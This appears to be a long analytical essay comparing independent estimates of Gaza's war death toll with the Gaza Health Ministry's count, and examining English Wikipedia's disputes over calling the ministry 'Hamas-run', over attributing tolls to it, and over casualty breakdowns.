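Jamaluddine and colleagues used three lists: the ministry's list of bodies identified in hospitals and morgues, deaths that relatives reported through its online form, and obituaries on social media. According to Al-Monitor (2025), they included only people whose deaths were confirmed by relatives, a morgue or a hospital. They estimated 64,260 direct deaths between 7 October 2023 and 30 June 2024, with a 95% confidence interval of 55,298 to 78,525. About 59% were women, children or elderly people. The ministry had counted 37,877 deaths. The study excluded indirect deaths, as LSHTM, the researchers' university, noted.

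The estimate's main weakness is that it is only partly independent of the count it was meant to test, because the ministry produced two of the three lists. It also depends on the choice of model, and the confidence intervals across the plausible models ran from 47,457 to 88,332. Any name in the study's data that the ministry later removed as a mistake was probably on only one list, which would have raised the estimate. Even 47,457 is 25% above the ministry's count, so none of these problems suggests that the count was too high.

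### The household survey

*Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* (Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) reports the first survey in this war designed to represent Gaza's whole population. The survey relied on interviews with families and used none of the ministry's records. The Palestinian Center for Policy and Survey Research carried out the fieldwork from 30 December 2024 to 5 January 2025. Its head, Khalil Shikaki, has polled in Gaza and the West Bank for decades (Cyprus Mail, 2026). He is also a co-author of the study, and the paper discloses that his centre was paid for the work.

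Interviewers visited 2,000 households in 200 places. In each household, one person aged 16 or over listed everybody who had lived there on 6 October 2023, then said what had happened to each of them. Completing the list before asking about deaths reduces the risk that two families will report the same death, because it is harder to add a cousin or neighbour from another household. Of the 9,729 people listed, 393 had died violently and 64 from other causes. The researchers then weighted the answers to match what they knew about the pre-war population's age, sex, home area and household size.

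Spagat and colleagues estimated 75,200 direct deaths by 5 January 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 63,600 to 86,800. The ministry's figure for the same period was 49,090, well below that range. The demographic makeup of the dead was similar, with women, children and people over 64 accounting for 56.2% of direct deaths in the survey and 54.0% in the ministry's records. Spagat and colleagues conclude that the ministry's figures are conservative and reliable. Their estimate supports "conservative" better than "reliable", because a count that misses about a third of deaths is reliable only as a minimum.

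The survey also found 16,300 deaths from other causes, compared with about 7,700 expected in peacetime. The difference, 8,540 (interval 4,540 to 12,500), is the best available measure of indirect deaths up to that date, and comes to about one for every nine direct deaths. A much-cited 2024 letter in *The Lancet* had projected that there could be four indirect deaths for every direct one, and a group of doctors had claimed that 62,413 people had died of starvation. The survey contradicts both for the period it covers. Conditions then worsened, and in August 2025 an international monitoring body declared famine in Gaza City, so the ratio of indirect to direct deaths has probably risen.

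The two kinds of death are not always distinct. The National (2026) described patients who died of sepsis after an injury, or because no surgeon was available, as cases that could go into either category.

The survey's most serious limitation is that interviewers could not enter northern Gaza, Gaza City or Rafah, where about a fifth of the pre-war population remained. The researchers instead interviewed people who had fled those areas and assumed that those who stayed had died at similar rates. If those who stayed had died at higher rates, the estimates could be 7–27% too low. The survey also missed any household in which nobody survived, and it treated an estimated 12,200 missing people as alive.

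Other weaknesses could have made the estimate too high. One of the ten interviewing teams recorded 100 of the 393 violent deaths, and without its data the estimate falls to 64,100 (54,100 to 74,100). The researchers attribute that team's high count to where it worked, including heavily bombed areas and shelters that gave priority to families with casualties. They found no discrepancies between its supervised and unsupervised interviews. Respondents may also have over-reported deaths. The published interval accounts only for sampling error. Even without that team's data, the lower end of the range is about 5,000 above the ministry's count.

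### The Max Planck estimates

The highest totals come from researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research in Germany and the Centre for Demographic Studies in Spain. In *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation*, Gómez-Ugarte, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimated 78,318 direct deaths by 31 December 2024, with an interval of 70,614 to 87,504. Their main aim was to measure the fall in life expectancy, which required an estimate of the death toll.

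Their model divides reported deaths by a reporting rate, the share of real deaths that the official count captures. At a rate of 60%, for example, 600 reported deaths give an estimate of 1,000. Since nobody knows the true rate, the model uses many values within a range for each age and sex group, and the spread of the results gives the interval.

The ranges come from Jamaluddine and colleagues' capture–recapture study, and the reported deaths, 21,822 in 2023 and 23,719 in 2024, come from the Gaza authorities via OCHA. The model therefore contains no new evidence about how many deaths the ministry missed. Gómez-Ugarte and colleagues say that their result is close enough to the survey's 75,200 to provide "robust mutual validation". The match supports the capture–recapture rate, but it shouldn't count as a third independent finding. Their estimate also includes about 1,000 Hamas fighters who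 died in Israel on 7 October 2023, whom a count of deaths in Gaza would exclude.

In November 2025 the team extended the analysis to 6 October 2025. The Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research announced in a press release, *Gaza* (2025), that the toll had probably passed 100,000, and Truthout reported a range of 99,997 to 125,915. *War, So Much War… Death, How Much Death* (Acosta, Alburez-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2026), a newer version of the analysis, puts direct deaths by the same date at more than 115,000 (range 104,000 to 129,000). The ministry had recorded 67,160 by then.

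Acosta and colleagues assume that the ministry was still missing about 40% of deaths in October 2025. Nobody has measured that share, because the latest fieldwork ended in January 2025. Dividing the ministry's count of 67,160 by 0.6 gives about 112,000, so most of their result follows from this assumption. Multiplying the count by the survey's ratio of estimate to count gives about 103,000, just below the bottom of their range. The ministry has kept adding older deaths to its list, which should narrow the gap, but later bombing may have left more bodies under the rubble and widened it. A toll above 100,000 is plausible, but the evidence for it is considerably weaker than for a toll of about 75,000 by January 2025.

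### "Missing" and "higher" percentages

People often confuse two ways of expressing the gap between an estimate and a count as a percentage. The share of deaths missing from the count is the gap divided by the estimate. The estimate's excess over the count is the gap divided by the count, and this percentage is larger because the count is smaller than the estimate.

The capture–recapture study estimated 64,260 direct deaths, 26,383 more than the ministry's count of 37,877. The estimate is 70% higher than the count, which means the ministry missed 41% of the estimated deaths. Scimex's *Deaths from traumatic injury in Gaza ‘exceptionally high’ and under-reported* reproduces *The Lancet*'s media release, which wrongly calls the estimate "41% higher" than the ministry's number. A figure 41% higher would be about 53,400, nearly 11,000 below the study's estimate.

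The survey's 34.7% has been misread in the same way. Spagat and colleagues write that the ministry's count of 49,090 was 34.7% below their estimate, so 34.7% is the share of estimated deaths missing from the count. The estimate is 26,110 deaths, or 53%, higher than the ministry's count. Middle East Eye wrongly reported the toll as a third higher than the official figures, and English Wikipedia's article on the war's casualties also wrongly gives the estimate as 34.7% higher than the ministry's count.

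The percentages also depend on when one looks up the ministry's number. OCHA's figures add up to 45,541 deaths by 31 December 2024, but the survey paper gives the ministry's count as 49,090 for a period ending five days later. At 2024's average of 65 deaths a day, those five days would have added about 325. Most of the remaining 3,200 or so were presumably deaths that the ministry registered later but dated to that period. The survey's estimate would have been about 64% higher than the count as it stood at the time, which is much closer to the capture–recapture result.

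The table gives the ministry's count as each study used it, or as it stood at the time. The count for Gómez-Ugarte and colleagues excludes the 1,000 fighters who died in Israel.

| Source | End date | Kinds of death | Result (interval) | Ministry's count | Excess over the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamaluddine and colleagues | 30 June 2024 | Direct | 64,260 (55,298–78,525) | 37,877 | 70% |
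| Gómez-Ugarte and colleagues | 31 December 2024 | Direct | 78,318 (70,614–87,504) | 45,541 | 72% |
| Spagat and colleagues | 5 January 2025 | Direct | 75,200 (63,600–86,800) | 49,090 | 53% |
| Spagat and colleagues | 5 January 2025 | Indirect | 8,540 (4,540–12,500) | Not in the count | – |
| Leaked Israeli database | May 2025 | Named Hamas and Islamic Jihad fighters | 8,900 | Not counted separately | – |
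| Acosta and colleagues | 6 October 2025 | Direct | More than 115,000 (104,000–129,000) | 67,160 | 71% |
| Anonymous Israeli briefing | January 2026 | Direct, without the missing | About 70,000 | 71,667 | 2% below |

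## Whether to call the ministry "Hamas-run"

Almost any Wikipedia article that gives a death toll for Gaza has to name the ministry, even if only to identify the count that an independent estimate corrects. During the war's first year, editors of the English Wikipedia argued over whether to put "Hamas-run" before the name. Both sides accepted that Hamas governed Gaza but disagreed about how the label would affect readers' trust in the number.

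By November 2023, some news organisations identified the ministry as controlled by Hamas and others did not, as FDD's *5 Things to Know About the Hamas-Run Gaza Health Ministry* (2023) observed. FDD, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, is an American think tank that wanted the media to be more wary of the ministry. It complained that both groups kept using the ministry's data. They had few alternatives. A reporter quoted in the *Washington Post* called the ministry's spokesperson the "only game in town" for casualty figures.

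### From talk pages to a formal question

The dispute on Wikipedia began on talk pages, the discussion pages attached to articles. Some editors added "Hamas-run" to articles and others removed it. Because the ministry's figures appear in many articles, an agreement on one page did not prevent the same argument on another. On 15 July 2024, editors opened a request for comment on whether articles citing the ministry's numbers should use the qualifier.

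The closer did not rule until 24 September, but most of the discussion took place within a short period in July, so editors were arguing from what people knew about nine months into the war. The ministry had not yet admitted that it had been adding relatives' reports without judicial review, which would have helped the editors who wanted a warning on its figures. Editors who thought a warning would mislead did not yet have the household survey's estimate of violent deaths, which was far above the ministry's count and would have helped their case.

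### The case for the qualifier

Supporters first argued that reliable publications routinely tie the ministry to Hamas. One editor told Jewish Journal that the BBC used the phrase "every single day", but the BBC's headlines vary. In August 2024, while the request was open, its headline on the count passing 40,000 ended with "Hamas-run health ministry says". Its 2025 headline about the alleged manipulation of the list has only "Gaza health ministry".

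Supporters also pointed out that Hamas is a belligerent in the war and is on several Western countries' terrorism lists. They argued that a government at war has an interest in how many of its people the enemy appears to have killed, so telling readers about the ministry's connection to Hamas was more neutral than leaving it out.

This concern is strongest in FDD's main example, the explosion in a courtyard of al-Ahli hospital on 17 October 2023. The ministry blamed an Israeli airstrike, a claim that FDD calls false. It later put the death toll at 471, while an American estimate was between 100 and 300. The first reports of more than 500 dead were partly the media's fault, because journalists had mistranslated a statement about more than 500 victims, a figure that included the injured.

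The ministry is part of a government at war with Israel. This matters a great deal when the ministry blames Israel for an explosion, because hospital records cannot show who caused it. It matters less for a running casualty total, which outsiders can compare with lists of names, earlier wars and surveys.

Supporters' remaining premise was that Wikipedia should not assume its readers know who runs Gaza. This is hard to dispute for an encyclopedia with a worldwide audience. Readers also can't tell from the ministry's name who runs it, because the Palestinian Authority has a health ministry too.

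Explaining this once per article would be enough to inform those readers, and supporters argued for using the qualifier on first mention. But one editor who spoke to Jewish Journal wanted it "anytime" the ministry's numbers appeared, and also doubted that the numbers should count as reliable. An editor with that view wants the qualifier to warn readers about the count, and a warning needs more justification than background information does.

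### The case against

Opponents replied that every ministry belongs to some government. They noted that Wikipedia does not write "the Israel-run IDF", "the Netanyahu-run IDF" or "the Democrat-run State Department". In their view, readers would assume that Gaza's health ministry answers to the people who govern Gaza.

The comparison with the army is weak because the Israel Defense Forces have the country's name in their own, so readers already know which party to the war is speaking. "Gaza Health Ministry" names a territory, and a reader could easily take it for a branch of the Palestinian Authority. "Democrat-run State Department" is a better comparison. The phrase would have been accurate in 2024, but it would still have encouraged readers to suspect a partisan motive behind the department's announcements.

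The opponents' more serious objection was that "Hamas-run" suggests that Hamas directly influences the numbers, and so casts doubt on a count that is widely viewed as reliable. The United Nations, the World Health Organization and Human Rights Watch have historically considered the ministry's figures reliable. If an article names the governing party beside only one institution's numbers, readers will assume there is a reason.

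This objection is hard to reconcile with the claim that the words are redundant. If readers already know that Hamas runs the ministry, a reminder should hardly lower their trust in its figures. Opponents of the label could answer that repeating a known fact beside every number does harm by implying that the fact is relevant to the number.

Supporters had a similar difficulty. They presented "Hamas-run" as neutral background, but they wanted it included because Hamas is a belligerent. That justifies putting the term next to a death toll only if readers should consider Hamas's role in the war when judging the toll.

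Both sides' arguments therefore depend on whether readers can infer anything about the accuracy of the ministry's count from Hamas's control of it. The evidence on accuracy was mixed in July 2024. The ministry's totals for earlier wars had been close to the United Nations' totals, but that spring it had made large revisions without explaining them. An editor could reasonably have wanted readers to know both facts, but the label "Hamas-run" doesn't convey either of them.

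Opponents also said that many outlets had dropped the phrase. A critic of the ministry, Asaf Romirowsky, partly supports them. Romirowsky, a historian who heads the group Scholars for Peace in the Middle East, told Jewish Journal that the *New York Times* and the Biden administration had adopted some of the "Hamas ministry of health" wording at the beginning of the war and then "stepped it back", with a lot of back-and-forth since. If he is right, an editor's conclusion about which wording the sources use would depend on which months of coverage the editor looked at.

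### Counting the sources

One editor reviewed the outlets on Wikipedia's list of reliable sources and found that 58% stated the ministry's link to Hamas. In a review of newspapers of record, meaning leading national papers with a reputation for authority, the share was 68%.

These majorities include any outlet that states the ministry's link to Hamas, even once and well down in an article, not only those that put "Hamas-run" before the ministry's name. They are good evidence that Wikipedia should tell readers about the link somewhere, but much weaker evidence that the link belongs in every sentence with a death toll.

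Other editors objected to how the reviews had counted, because some of the articles were reprinted agency reports. If ten newspapers run the same agency report, a count of outlets records ten uses of a phrase that one newsroom chose. The newspapers did accept the wording when they printed it, so the reprints have some value as evidence, but less than ten separate judgements would.

Some of the articles were also old, so an outlet that wrote "Hamas-run" in October 2023 and stopped in the spring would still count as stating the link if the reviewer had found the earlier article. This would inflate the result if outlets were generally dropping the phrase, as opponents said they were.

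The third objection was that German, French and Spanish papers had too much weight among the newspapers of record. As a hypothetical example, suppose the review had covered 25 papers, of which 17 (68%) stated the link. If eight of those 17 were the only German, French or Spanish papers in the review, then nine of the remaining 17 papers, all in English, stated it, or 53%.

An editor had cited several German sources that used the qualifier. Opponents replied that the English Wikipedia prefers English sources and that the German press is one-sided in favour of Israel. Wikipedia does prefer English sources, but it allows sources in other languages. The complaint about one-sidedness has little basis in policy, which allows biased sources. Romirowsky also said that German outlets' positions on Israel vary between left and right. A better reason to give German papers less weight is that the dispute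 was about an English phrase, and their wording is limited evidence of how English-language writers usually name the ministry.

All three objections make the percentages less certain, but none shows that most reliable sources leave out the ministry's link to Hamas. Somebody would have had to repeat the review using only recent English articles by the outlets' own staff to establish that.

One suggestion was to use the qualifier in proportion to its use in the sources. This would have been hard to carry out, although it sounds like a direct application of due weight. In an article that names the ministry 50 times, applying the 58% figure would have meant using the qualifier in 29 mentions and omitting it from 21, and editors would have had to agree on which mentions to qualify.

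The 58% figure is also the wrong number to copy, because it is a share of outlets rather than of mentions. An outlet that names the ministry five times in an article and explains the ministry's link to Hamas once makes the connection in only a fifth of its mentions. Matching that practice would bring Wikipedia close to one explanation per article, roughly what supporters of a first-mention rule wanted. Editors did not adopt the suggestion.

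### The ruling and its exception

The closer found a consensus for leaving "Hamas-run" and labels like it off the ministry's name, except where the link to Hamas is "otherwise discussed and relevant". The ruling presumably also covers variants such as "Hamas-controlled".

Editors opposed the qualifier by about three to one, and the closer looked for a reason in policy to overrule the majority. The closer wrote that supporters of the qualifier "mainly rely on a numerical argument about sources". Other editors had criticised that argument on several points, and the closer thought it "far from overriding enough" to prevail against many well-reasoned comments from opponents.

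Supporters of "Hamas-run" faced a majority of three to one, so they needed to show that policy required the phrase, and a disputed count of outlets could not do that. The figures of 58% and 68% might have counted for more if the editors had split evenly. Even an undisputed count might have failed, because sources report many true things about the ministry that Wikipedia doesn't repeat at each mention, such as the salaries that Ramallah pays to its staff. The closer did not find that the phrase is false or that reliable sources avoid it.

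The exception applies only if the text already discusses the connection with Hamas and the connection is relevant there. A table of deaths by month would meet neither condition. A passage on how Hamas replaced hospital directors in 2007 would meet both, and so would an account of Israeli officials rejecting a toll because Hamas governs Gaza. It is harder to decide cases in between, such as when an editor adds a sentence about Hamas to a paragraph on casualties and then argues that the paragraph now discusses the connection. The word "otherwise" seems to exclude this, but under the closing, editors still judge what is relevant.

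English Wikipedia's article on the ministry lists it under the "Government of Hamas" in the summary box, but the opening paragraph describes the ministry's work without mentioning Hamas. In October 2026 the article on the war's casualties credited its overall toll to the Gaza Health Ministry and the Israeli Ministry of Foreign Affairs, with no qualifier on either. A reader of the casualties article may therefore have to follow a link to learn which government the Gaza ministry belongs to.

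### How critics received it

Jewish Journal brought the decision to a wider public a month later, when it reported a "near total ban". This is a fair summary for sentences that give casualty figures, but the line under the headline said that editors had decided on the name "without any qualifier", which leaves out the exception. The conservative blog Legal Insurrection also dropped "near total" from the headline of *Wikipedia Editors Won’t Allow Gaza Health Ministry to be Called ‘Hamas Run’* (2024), and wrote that "leftists who control Wikipedia" were protecting Hamas. The argument it quoted under the headline, that the qualifier casts doubt on the numbers, was Jewish Journal's summary of one side's case, not the closer's ruling.

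One of the editors who objected in Jewish Journal called it "simply false" to argue that sources don't use the qualifier. That is a fair reply to any opponent who argued that, and the BBC's headline from August 2024 supports it. But it does not undermine the ruling, because the closer accepted that supporters had an argument from sources and found it too weak to outweigh the rest.

Another objection was that "a terrorist group shouldn't be treated as equal to a real country". The neutrality policy gives this little support, since it has no separate standard of courtesy for recognised states. Readers might well want to know that Hamas is on terrorism lists, but the listings concern Hamas's conduct and are not evidence of whether hospital staff recorded deaths correctly.

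Romirowsky objected to the count itself, saying that the wording fits a Hamas propaganda narrative of "aggrandizing casualties". Later survey and statistical estimates suggest that the total was too low rather than inflated, which weakens this argument for putting a warning beside it. The ministry's record of unexplained revisions would be better grounds for the qualifier.

One editor who criticized the exception saw "some wiggle room" in it but predicted that "pro-Hamas editors" would ignore it, and another called it vague "window dressing". The wording is vague, for the reasons above. A few articles aren't enough to test the prediction, but editors have not removed the connection to Hamas everywhere, since it appears in the summary box on the ministry's own page.

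The editor who called Wikipedia "a numbers game" also doubted that most participants had read the discussion. The closer judged that many of the opposing comments were well reasoned, which partly answers that doubt, but this is one volunteer's reading and doesn't show how many other participants simply joined the larger side. Another editor asked what the point of participating was when "you're always outnumbered". If editors who feel that way stop taking part, later discussions will be more lopsided, whatever the merits of the arguments.

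### How news organisations word it

The ruling applies only to the English Wikipedia, and some publications have kept the phrase. Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia Editors Title Article “Nuseirat Rescue and Massacre”* (2025) wrote that the "Hamas-run Gaza Health Ministry" had "claimed" a death toll, and mentioned the previous year's ban in a parenthesis between the two. Wikipedia's neutrality policy discourages the verb "claimed". In 2026 the Catalan newspaper Ara went further and left out the ministry, calling the figure "Hamas's death toll" in a headline about the Israeli army's briefing.

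In its 2026 reports, the Associated Press describes the ministry as part of the Hamas-led government and adds that its records are viewed as generally reliable. Readers learn about the Hamas connection, as supporters of the qualifier wanted, and about the figures' good reputation, which opponents feared "Hamas-run" would obscure. The description of the records as reliable needs some care, because the count is reliable only as a minimum.

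This wording takes a sentence or two, so it works better as a single explanation in an article than as a label on each figure. The Wikipedia ruling may allow it, because a short passage on which government the ministry belongs to and how outsiders have judged its records would discuss the connection and explain why it is relevant. After that, the article could use the plain name. Editors who read the exception narrowly might still object if the passage's only purpose was to bring Hamas into a paragraph about the death toll.

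## Stating a toll as fact, attributing it, or giving several figures

The ruling of September 2024 settled how articles should name the ministry in a sentence about its figures, but not whether the sentence has to name it at all. Editors of the English Wikipedia's main article on the war had argued over that second question in the spring, when the ministry still could not identify by name many of the dead it had counted.

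### What each form tells a reader

The English Wikipedia article on the war's casualties puts deaths in Gaza at 74,370 as of October 2026. Stating that number in Wikipedia's own voice implies that no serious source disputes it, but doesn't show who did the counting or what the count leaves out. "At least 74,370" would partly fix this and fit the independent estimates better.

The phrase "according to the Gaza Health Ministry" identifies the source of a toll but not its reliability. It could introduce either a spokesman's guess or a list of names checked against a population registry. Some readers will take the phrase as a warning about the figure, while others will trust the figure more because a health ministry sounds official.

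An article can also give several figures side by side, such as the ministry's 49,090 and the household survey's 75,200 for the period up to 5 January 2025. Readers then learn that the toll is uncertain and in which direction the ministry's count probably errs. But figures listed together look independent and comparable, and often they are neither. Ramallah's health ministry, for example, published a daily casualty report until January 2025. It is supposed to confirm Gaza's figures with its own staff, but the Washington Institute study found that it had apparently copied them from the Gaza ministry's public releases, so an article that listed both ministries' figures would be giving the same count twice.

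### Does Israel's objection make the count disputed?

In March 2024 the *lead*, or opening section, of Wikipedia's article on the Israel–Hamas war stated that more than 30,000 Palestinians had been killed in Gaza "during the conflict". One editor opened a discussion, archived in *Talk:Israel–Hamas war/Archive 42* (2024), by objecting that this phrase left the perpetrator unnamed. The editor wanted "since the start of the Israeli operation" instead. Another editor thought the existing wording slightly more accurate, because readers might take "operation" to mean only the ground invasion.

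Neither version named the ministry, although the Associated Press sentence that the first editor quoted in support ended with "health officials in the territory said". Leaving out the source also made the argument about blame harder to settle. The ministry's total does not separate deaths from Israeli attacks from other killings, such as those by friendly fire. Israeli attacks no doubt account for the great majority, but the total does not support assigning every death to Israel.

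On 22 March, editors disagreed about attribution while discussing whether the lead should give the number of women killed. One argued that if reliable sources wrote "according to the Gaza Health Ministry", the article had to do the same. Another replied that attribution should depend on whether anyone besides Israel seriously disputed the numbers. The first answered that the numbers were disputed if Israel was disputing them.

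Both rules give bad results if editors apply them strictly. Under the first, a government at war could force editors to attribute any figure by denying it, without giving a reason. Under the second, editors could ignore a well-founded objection because of who made it, even though Israel has a copy of the population registry and might be the first to spot false names.

A third editor wrote that Israel had attacked the ministry's motives but had not backed its doubts with evidence of past or present errors, and that no party had directly questioned the number of women. The editor added that governments often play down their own losses in a war to protect their legitimacy, so Hamas's interest in a high toll was less obvious than Israel claimed. Judging an objection by the reasons behind it is a better test, but the editor still gave too much credit to the breakdown by age and sex, which turned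 out within weeks to be much less reliable than the total.

One of the editors who opposed attribution added that, according to serious sources, the numbers were too low. If so, the ministry isn't exaggerating, but its total is still wrong, which makes this a poor reason to state the total as fact.

### Headlines, articles and habit

The dispute resumed on 29 April on Wikipedia's *Talk:Israel–Hamas war* (2024), where one editor argued that it did not matter whether news reports attributed the toll if they clearly treated it as fact. The editor cited a headline that referred to 30,000 Palestinians, "most of them civilians", without naming a source. The other side replied that Wikipedia does not treat headlines as reliable, and that news organisations almost always attributed the toll in the text below them. The first editor then produced articles that stated the 30,000 figure without attribution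 in the text too, and said that attributing an uncontested figure would cast doubt on it.

Neither kind of evidence proves much about whether journalists doubted the count. Headline writers are short of space and often leave out sources. Reporters attribute many facts that nobody contests, such as the number of people hurt in a car crash, because they did not see the events themselves. "Health officials said" may therefore reflect only the usual practice. Articles that examined the ministry's methods would have been better evidence. In April 2024 they would have supported attribution, because the ministry had no names for 46% of the deaths it had counted by the end of March.

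A Wikipedia editor could defend stating "at least 72,000" without attribution much more easily now than "more than 30,000" in the spring of 2024. The casualties article reports that on 3 March 2026 the ministry published the names of 72,004 people, far more than the 60,199 on the list from Tech for Palestine. If that is right, only about 2,400 of the 74,370 deaths lack a published name.

### The request for comment of May 2024

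On 6 May 2024 an editor opened a request for comment on how the lead should describe casualties in Gaza. It asked four questions:

1. Should the article attribute the figures, with the words "according to the Gaza Health Ministry"?
2. Should it include Israel's claim to have killed an estimated 13,000 militants?
3. How should it describe the women and children among the dead, if at all?
4. Should it call people under 18 "children" or "minors"?

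The proposer answered yes to the first question and linked to 13 news organisations, including Reuters, the BBC and Arab News, that attributed the toll to the ministry, with or without "Hamas-run". The proposer argued that Wikipedia could not state the toll in its own voice when its sources generally did not. Another editor agreed, saying it was useful to explain where the data came from.

Both also answered yes to the second question. The number of militants killed is clearly relevant, and the proposed sentence attributed it to Israeli forces. But a lead that gave about 34,000 deaths and then 13,000 militants would have invited readers to subtract and conclude that 21,000 civilians had died. The first figure comes from the ministry and the second from the Israeli army, and attributing each correctly would not have warned readers that the two are hard to reconcile. A breakdown from March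 2024, which the casualties article cites, put adult men at 43.5% of the dead, or about 14,800 of 34,000. Nearly nine in ten of those men would have had to be militants, unless the ministry's count had missed a large number of fighters.

On the fourth question, the proposer preferred "minors" because some readers take "children" to mean people under 13. Another editor thought that "minors" obscured the facts by suggesting older teenagers. A third first wanted to know which ages the data covered. That was the most useful answer, since sources use different age limits. The Max Planck researchers' figure for children, for instance, covers only those under 15.

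Other editors criticized the request itself. One called it "a blatant abuse of the RFC process", saying that nobody had discussed its points beforehand, even superficially. But the same editor had debated one of those points, attribution, on the same page a week earlier. Critics also complained that the request was unsigned and was neither short nor neutral. The proposer replied that it did not matter who had opened it, and that it was as concise as the number of questions allowed. The complaint about length had some merit. The request offered four choices for the third question and two for each of the others, which made 32 possible versions of one paragraph, and a closer would have struggled to find a consensus for any of them.

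By 10 May, four days after the formal request opened, editors were arguing about procedure on the page where they report breaches of the special rules for restricted topics. Wikipedia's Arbitration Enforcement (2024) shows that the proposer, accused of making the request prematurely, responded by listing earlier discussions, including "Per the Gaza Health Ministry", "Casualty count" and "Hamas exaggeration in the lead". Editors had already spent months on the same question. The casualties article now does in practice what the proposer wanted, by attributing its overall total in the sentence that gives it.

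### The 70% that the records no longer supported

The third question in the request grew out of a dispute about how the lead described the deaths of women and children. In late April one editor objected that somebody had removed the statement that they made up a majority of the dead. The lead still included the numbers, which were over 14,000 children and 9,000 women among some 34,000 dead. That is 68%, close to the 70% that many newspapers and politicians were quoting.

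In one exchange, editors disagreed about whether to say outright that most of the dead were women and children, though nobody asked whether the numbers were right. One editor found it clunky to spell out a majority that was plain from the numbers, and noted that the lead of the article on the 7 October attack used no such language about its victims. Another thought some readers couldn't or wouldn't add up the figures. A compromise proposal gave percentages, 41% children and 26% women.

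The figures in Wikipedia's lead were already doubtful. The March 2024 breakdown put men at 43.5% of the dead, children at 31.2% and women at 25.3%, so women and children made up 56.5%. The higher share came from the Government Media Office, and the United Nations stopped using that office's breakdown on 8 May, two days after the request opened. The ministry's own data imply that about 10,900 of the deaths reported by 30 April were children, at least 3,000 fewer than Wikipedia's lead gave, though the lead's figure for women was about right.

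The request's third question offered these descriptions:

| Option | Wording | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 3A | "a majority", with 14,000 children and 9,000 women | Right about the majority, wrong about children |
| 3B | "including" 14,000 children and 9,000 women | Wrong about children |
| 3C | "a majority consisting of women and children" | Right |
| 3D | No description | Nothing to correct |

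The proposer and another editor chose 3B, partly because they trusted readers to do the arithmetic. Its precise numbers made the sentence look better sourced but tied it to a breakdown that was soon corrected. The vaguer 3C would have stayed accurate after the correction, because 58% is still a majority.

Attribution would not have helped and might have made things worse. The request proposed putting "according to the Gaza Health Ministry" before the casualty figures. Wikipedia, like many news reports, would then probably have credited the media office's figures to the ministry. A reader who later saw the ministry's own records would have concluded that the ministry had removed 3,000 children from its death toll, although the higher number had not come from the ministry.

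Even 3C would eventually have needed replacing. The casualties article cites ministry figures from September 2025 in which children make up at least 30% of the dead and women about 16%, together 46%. The lower share for women is probably due at least partly to a separate category for elderly people. Whether women and children are a majority can therefore depend on whether elderly women are counted as women, and a lead sentence has little room to explain that.

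The lead of the casualties article still gives a figure of 70%. It now correctly limits this to Palestinians killed in residential buildings or similar housing, but omits that the UN human rights office had verified only some of those deaths. Further down, the article gives the old and new percentages in separate paragraphs. It wrongly attributes the May 2024 change to "more formal investigations". The United Nations had switched from one Gaza source to another and had not investigated the deaths itself.

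### The toll at al-Ahli hospital

The wrong number in the 70% case came from a real source, but the first widely reported toll for the explosion at al-Ahli hospital, more than 500 dead, was a mistranslation. The sentence "According to the Gaza Health Ministry, more than 500 people died" would have followed the news reports and satisfied the rules on attribution, but it would have credited the ministry with a claim it had not made.

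Attribution protects readers only if the named source gave the figure. If the statement was in another language, editors have to check the original, and few who rely on English news reports can do so. The risk of misattribution is highest in the first hours after an event, when many outlets repeat one agency's translation and so seem to confirm it.

Wikipedia's article on the explosion now lists several tolls by source in its *infobox*, the summary box beside the opening text. This suits a single incident on which official sources disagree so widely. The ministry's later toll of 471 is 57% above the high end of the American estimate of 100 to 300 and almost five times the low end. An average would be a figure that no source reported, and giving only one toll would hide a disagreement that serious news organisations have reported.

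But a list with a source beside each number doesn't tell readers how the sources arrived at their numbers, or whether any of them had access to the bodies. An editor could also easily add "500+ (early reports)" as another entry, and readers would mistake a translation error for a rival estimate. The 500 belongs in the article's text, where there is room to explain the mistake.

The disagreement about al-Ahli matters much less for the toll of the whole war. If the lowest American figure were right and the ministry's running total still included all the excess, that total would be too high by 371, or half of one percent. The casualties article mentions the explosion only as an event with significant civilian casualties and gives no toll.

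### Adding up the casualties article

As of 28 November 2026, the English Wikipedia's article on casualties of the war opened with a total of at least 77,632 dead. No single organisation counted all of these deaths. The total comes from several additions, some of which readers can see only by combining the lead with a table.

| Component | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Palestinians in Gaza | 74,370 |
| Palestinians in the West Bank | 1,216 |
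| All Palestinians | 75,586 |
| Israelis | 2,046 |
| Total in the lead | 77,632 |

The first number in the article is 3,262 higher than the toll for Gaza alone because it covers all of Israel and Palestine. The lead explains this, but in a bracket after the figures.

The sentence attributes its total to the Gaza Health Ministry and the Israeli Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The Gaza ministry counts only deaths in Gaza, so the 1,216 deaths in the West Bank need another source, but the sentence doesn't give one. The article's references and later text also point to Israel's Defence Ministry as a source for Israeli deaths. That ministry's October 2025 figure of 1,152 covers soldiers, police and other security personnel, including some who died from accidents, illness or suicide. If the 2,046 includes all 1,152, the total adds Israeli deaths from illness to a Palestinian count meant to exclude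 such deaths.

The difference is small compared with 77,632, but a combined total can hide such differences. The sentence includes an attribution, a date and the words "at least", but readers still can't learn from it that the two sides' figures follow different rules.

The date matters too, because an old total with a clear date is still correct for that date but becomes wrong when somebody repeats it as the current toll. The lead gives its figures as of 9 October, seven weeks before the copy. By 2 December the ministry's count was 74,808, which was 438 above the article's. Other parts of the article are older, such as a box about the famine that gives more than 440 deaths as of September 2025, over a year before the copy. The article also gives two figures for civilians killed in the 7 October attack, 828 in the table and 815 in the text.

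### Where "~59,496" civilians came from

The table gives the number of civilians killed in Gaza as "~59,496", or about 80% of the total. That is exactly 0.8 times the latest total, 74,370. Somebody almost certainly applied an older percentage to that total, since neither the ministry nor the Israeli army has published such a count of civilians.

Another table in the same article shows two likely origins for the percentage, both from 2024. Adam Gaffney, a critical care doctor at Harvard Medical School, assumed in May that as many civilian men as women had been killed. In August, Michael Spagat started from the figure that 41.2% of the dead were males aged 15 to 69. He wrote that "we must guess" how many of them were combatants, and suggested half as an estimate generous to the Israeli army. That would make 20.6% of the dead combatants and about 80% civilians.

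If the figure rests on Spagat's reasoning, the editors applied a deliberately rough guess about 39,145 deaths to a total almost twice as large and presented the result as a five-digit number. The "~" in front does little to show how rough the estimate is. The extrapolation also assumes that the civilian share stayed the same for two more years, through a long truce, a renewed offensive and another ceasefire.

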